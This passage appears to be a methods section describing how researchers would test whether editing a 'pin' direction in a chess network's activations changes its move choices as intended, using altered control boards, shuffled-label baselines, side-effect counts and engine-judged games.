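Black can win the pinned knight by attacking it with a pawn on d5 or f5, because the knight can't move away. If the edit removes only the pin, these two pawn moves should become less attractive, while the ranking of Black's other moves should stay much the same.

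Two altered boards provide references. Putting the white bishop on e2 instead of f1 ends the pin but keeps the alignment, and leaves Black's legal moves unchanged. Putting the black rook on d8 instead of e8 removes both the pin and the alignment. The researchers would run the network on all three boards, with and without the edit:

| What the edit does | Original board (pin) | Bishop on e2 (alignment, no pin) | Rook on d8 (neither) |
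|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the pin | The two pawn moves lose value | Little change | Little change |
| Removes the alignment | The two pawn moves lose value | Values move towards those with the rook on d8 | Little change |
| Disturbs the network | Many unrelated moves change | Many unrelated moves change | Many unrelated moves change |

Some change is likely on the last two boards even if the direction accurately represents pins, because subtracting it when there is no pin pushes the activations outside their usual range. The researchers should repeat the test with an edit that acts only when the probe detects a pin.

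The full test would use about 1,000 sets of three boards based on positions from real games. The pin vector would come from separate positions. The test would use half of the sets to choose the layer and strength, and the other half to measure the results. The alignment direction and 50 vectors from shuffled labels would go through the same process, at equal lengths and at equal multiples of the natural differences.

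For each original board, the researchers would record whether the edit switches the network's top move to the one it plays with the bishop on e2, which is the intended change. They would separately count the original boards where the top move switches to a different move.

To count side effects, researchers would take 2,000 ordinary, pin-free positions where the unedited network chooses a strong engine's best move. If the edited network misses that move in 30 of them, the loss rate is 1.5%, with a standard error of about 0.27 percentage points. If it misses none, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15%. Researchers would also need positions where the unedited network chooses the wrong move, to see whether the edit corrects any.

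Finally, the edited network would play the unedited one from several hundred openings, with each side playing both colours. A network that can't recognise pins should play worse, so a lower score alone wouldn't show a side effect. A strong engine would therefore need to compare both networks' moves in the positions from these games. Suppose the edited network's moves are worse by 20 hundredths of a pawn in positions with a pin and by 1 hundredth elsewhere. If one position in ten has a pin, the total loss over ten moves is:

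1 × 20 + 9 × 1 = 29

Almost a third of the damage would then come from positions without pins, although the loss in each is too small to notice in most puzzles.
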